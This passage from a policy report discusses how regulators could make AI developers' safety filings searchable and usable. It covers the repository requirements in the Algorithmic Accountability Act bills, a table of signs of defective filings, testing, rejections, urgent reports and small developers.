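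The five irrelevant passages might concern attacks on the developer's offices, and a reader can skip them in a few minutes. The nine missing passages are a bigger problem because the reader doesn't know about them. They may use terms the reader didn't search for, and one may be the only place the developer admits that the safeguards were off. If the developer consistently labelled every passage with a code for the risk it discusses, a reader could find all the relevant ones.

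Recall alone would be easy to game. If the report has 600 passages and the search returns every one, recall is 100% and precision is 4%. An authority should set a minimum for both recall and precision, and the recall minimum should be higher.

Finding the 24 passages takes the most work. Two people should read the report independently, mark what they consider relevant and settle their differences. Doing this for one or two risks per report would be reasonable. The result also depends on the search tool, so the authority has to use the same tool for every filing it compares. A tool that matches meanings will probably do better than one that matches letters.

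### The repository in the Algorithmic Accountability Act bills

Even a usable filing can be published on a government website that people can't use. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, sets detailed requirements for a government site that publishes information from company filings. The bill would require companies to assess automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, and to send summary reports to the FTC. It wouldn't cover a frontier model just for being powerful, but a safety archive could use many of its website requirements.

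The FTC would have to put part of each report in a public repository that is easy to find on its website. Users could sort and search by several characteristics at once, such as company, date and type of decision, and download everything or only their search results. The site would also have to show when the FTC last updated it and what kinds of information it leaves out. Disclosing what is left out is useful because people who search a partial archive may otherwise take an empty result as proof that nothing happened.

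Two details of the bill would suit AI safety less well. The FTC would update the repository only once a quarter, and developers can replace a frontier model faster than that. The bill would also require the FTC to publish the types of metrics that companies use to judge performance, but it wouldn't require the results. People could sort companies in several ways but couldn't compare how well their systems work.

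The bill requires the repository to follow best practices for user experience and accessibility, such as those in the *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act* (U.S. Congress, 2018), but it doesn't explicitly require research with users. That law requires federal agencies to design public websites around users' needs, gather data on how people behave, and keep testing, all "to the greatest extent practicable". The White House's *Delivering a Digital First Public Experience*, the guidance on implementing the law, also promotes user-centred design. The FTC would therefore have to take user testing of its website seriously, but nothing in the bill would make it or the companies test whether readers can understand a report. Companies would have to consult affected groups about the assessment itself, but not about whether the report is easy to understand.

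The 2025 bill leaves most decisions about format to the FTC, which would have to ensure that the reports are accessible and machine-readable. It would have to weigh structured reports, which are easier to compare, against narrative ones, which are more detailed and flexible. It could also accept incomplete reports. Companies would have to list any requirements they had tried and failed to meet and explain why, which is much more useful than writing "not applicable".

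The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) had the same repository clause and expired without passing. The 2025 bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025). LegiScan also lists the related House bill, H.R. 5511, as in committee.

### Signs that a filing has failed

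| Failure | Sign | What the authority should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned pages | A click selects the whole page; a search for "the" finds nothing | Return the file and ask for the original text |
| Faulty text recognition | A copied sentence pastes as nonsense | Return the file |
| Tables as images | Nobody can select a single cell; a search misses a number that is visible on the page | Ask for the table as data |
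| Renamed models | A name has no code in the register, or two "different" models have identical results | Ask for the model code and list both names under it |
| Missing earlier versions | A "replaces" code leads nowhere; two copies have the same date but different text | Obtain the missing version and add it to the archive |
| Data that contradict the prose | The summary and the record give different values for the same test and conditions | Mark both as disputed until the developer explains |
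| Empty answers | "Not applicable" appears in fields that apply to every model | Ask for a value or a reason |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations, so the authority should ask the developer about them before accusing anyone. Two models may have identical results because one is a cheaper configuration of the other, and a developer may have skipped a version number because it never released that version.

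### Who should test, and what happens after a rejection

Developers should run the automated tests first, using the same free software as the authority, so that few files fail on arrival. The authority, or an independent body it hires, should recruit and pay the readers for the timed test, including the readers with disabilities. Developers shouldn't supply these readers, because staff who wrote the report know where everything is, and a developer could choose outside readers who had read its previous reports. An auditor with access to the logs is best placed to investigate contradictions between the prose and the data.

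Software can finish the first three tests within minutes of an upload and flag suspicious values, and the authority can immediately reject a file that fails them. To keep the slower tests from delaying every filing, it could accept the rest provisionally and allow itself perhaps ten working days for the tests that need people. The timed test would be most useful if run on a draft template and one or two volunteers' reports before the rules take effect, while a confusing field is still easy to change.

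A developer whose filing is rejected should get a list of the exact faults, with the field or page number of each, and a short deadline for fixing them, such as five working days. The corrected file should keep the same identifiers and state whether anything changed besides the format. Otherwise, a company could quietly improve its results while fixing a table. The authority should keep the rejected file, with the date it arrived, and fine the developer only if it misses the deadline or keeps making the same mistake.

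Urgent reports need an exception to the format checks. When a developer has 24 hours to report an imminent danger to life, a prompt plain email is better than a valid file that arrives days later. Staff can enter the facts into the database themselves and ask for the missing fields later. A company could also use strict format checks as an excuse for delay, so a rejection shouldn't extend the legal deadline.

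Small developers have fewer people to handle these requirements. Few of them will have to file under the current state laws, but a broader federal law or an audit rule could cover more. The authority could offer a free web form like the SEC's form for filing fees, fill in the codes it already holds, publish a complete sample filing and let companies try the system for a few months without penalties. The 2025 Senate bill would require the FTC to provide templates, along with guidance and training materials to help companies work out whether the law covers them.

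Small developers should still have to report safeguard settings and model versions, because a result without them is as hard to interpret from a company of 20 people as from OpenAI. Longer deadlines and fewer narrative sections would save small developers more work than leaving out these details.
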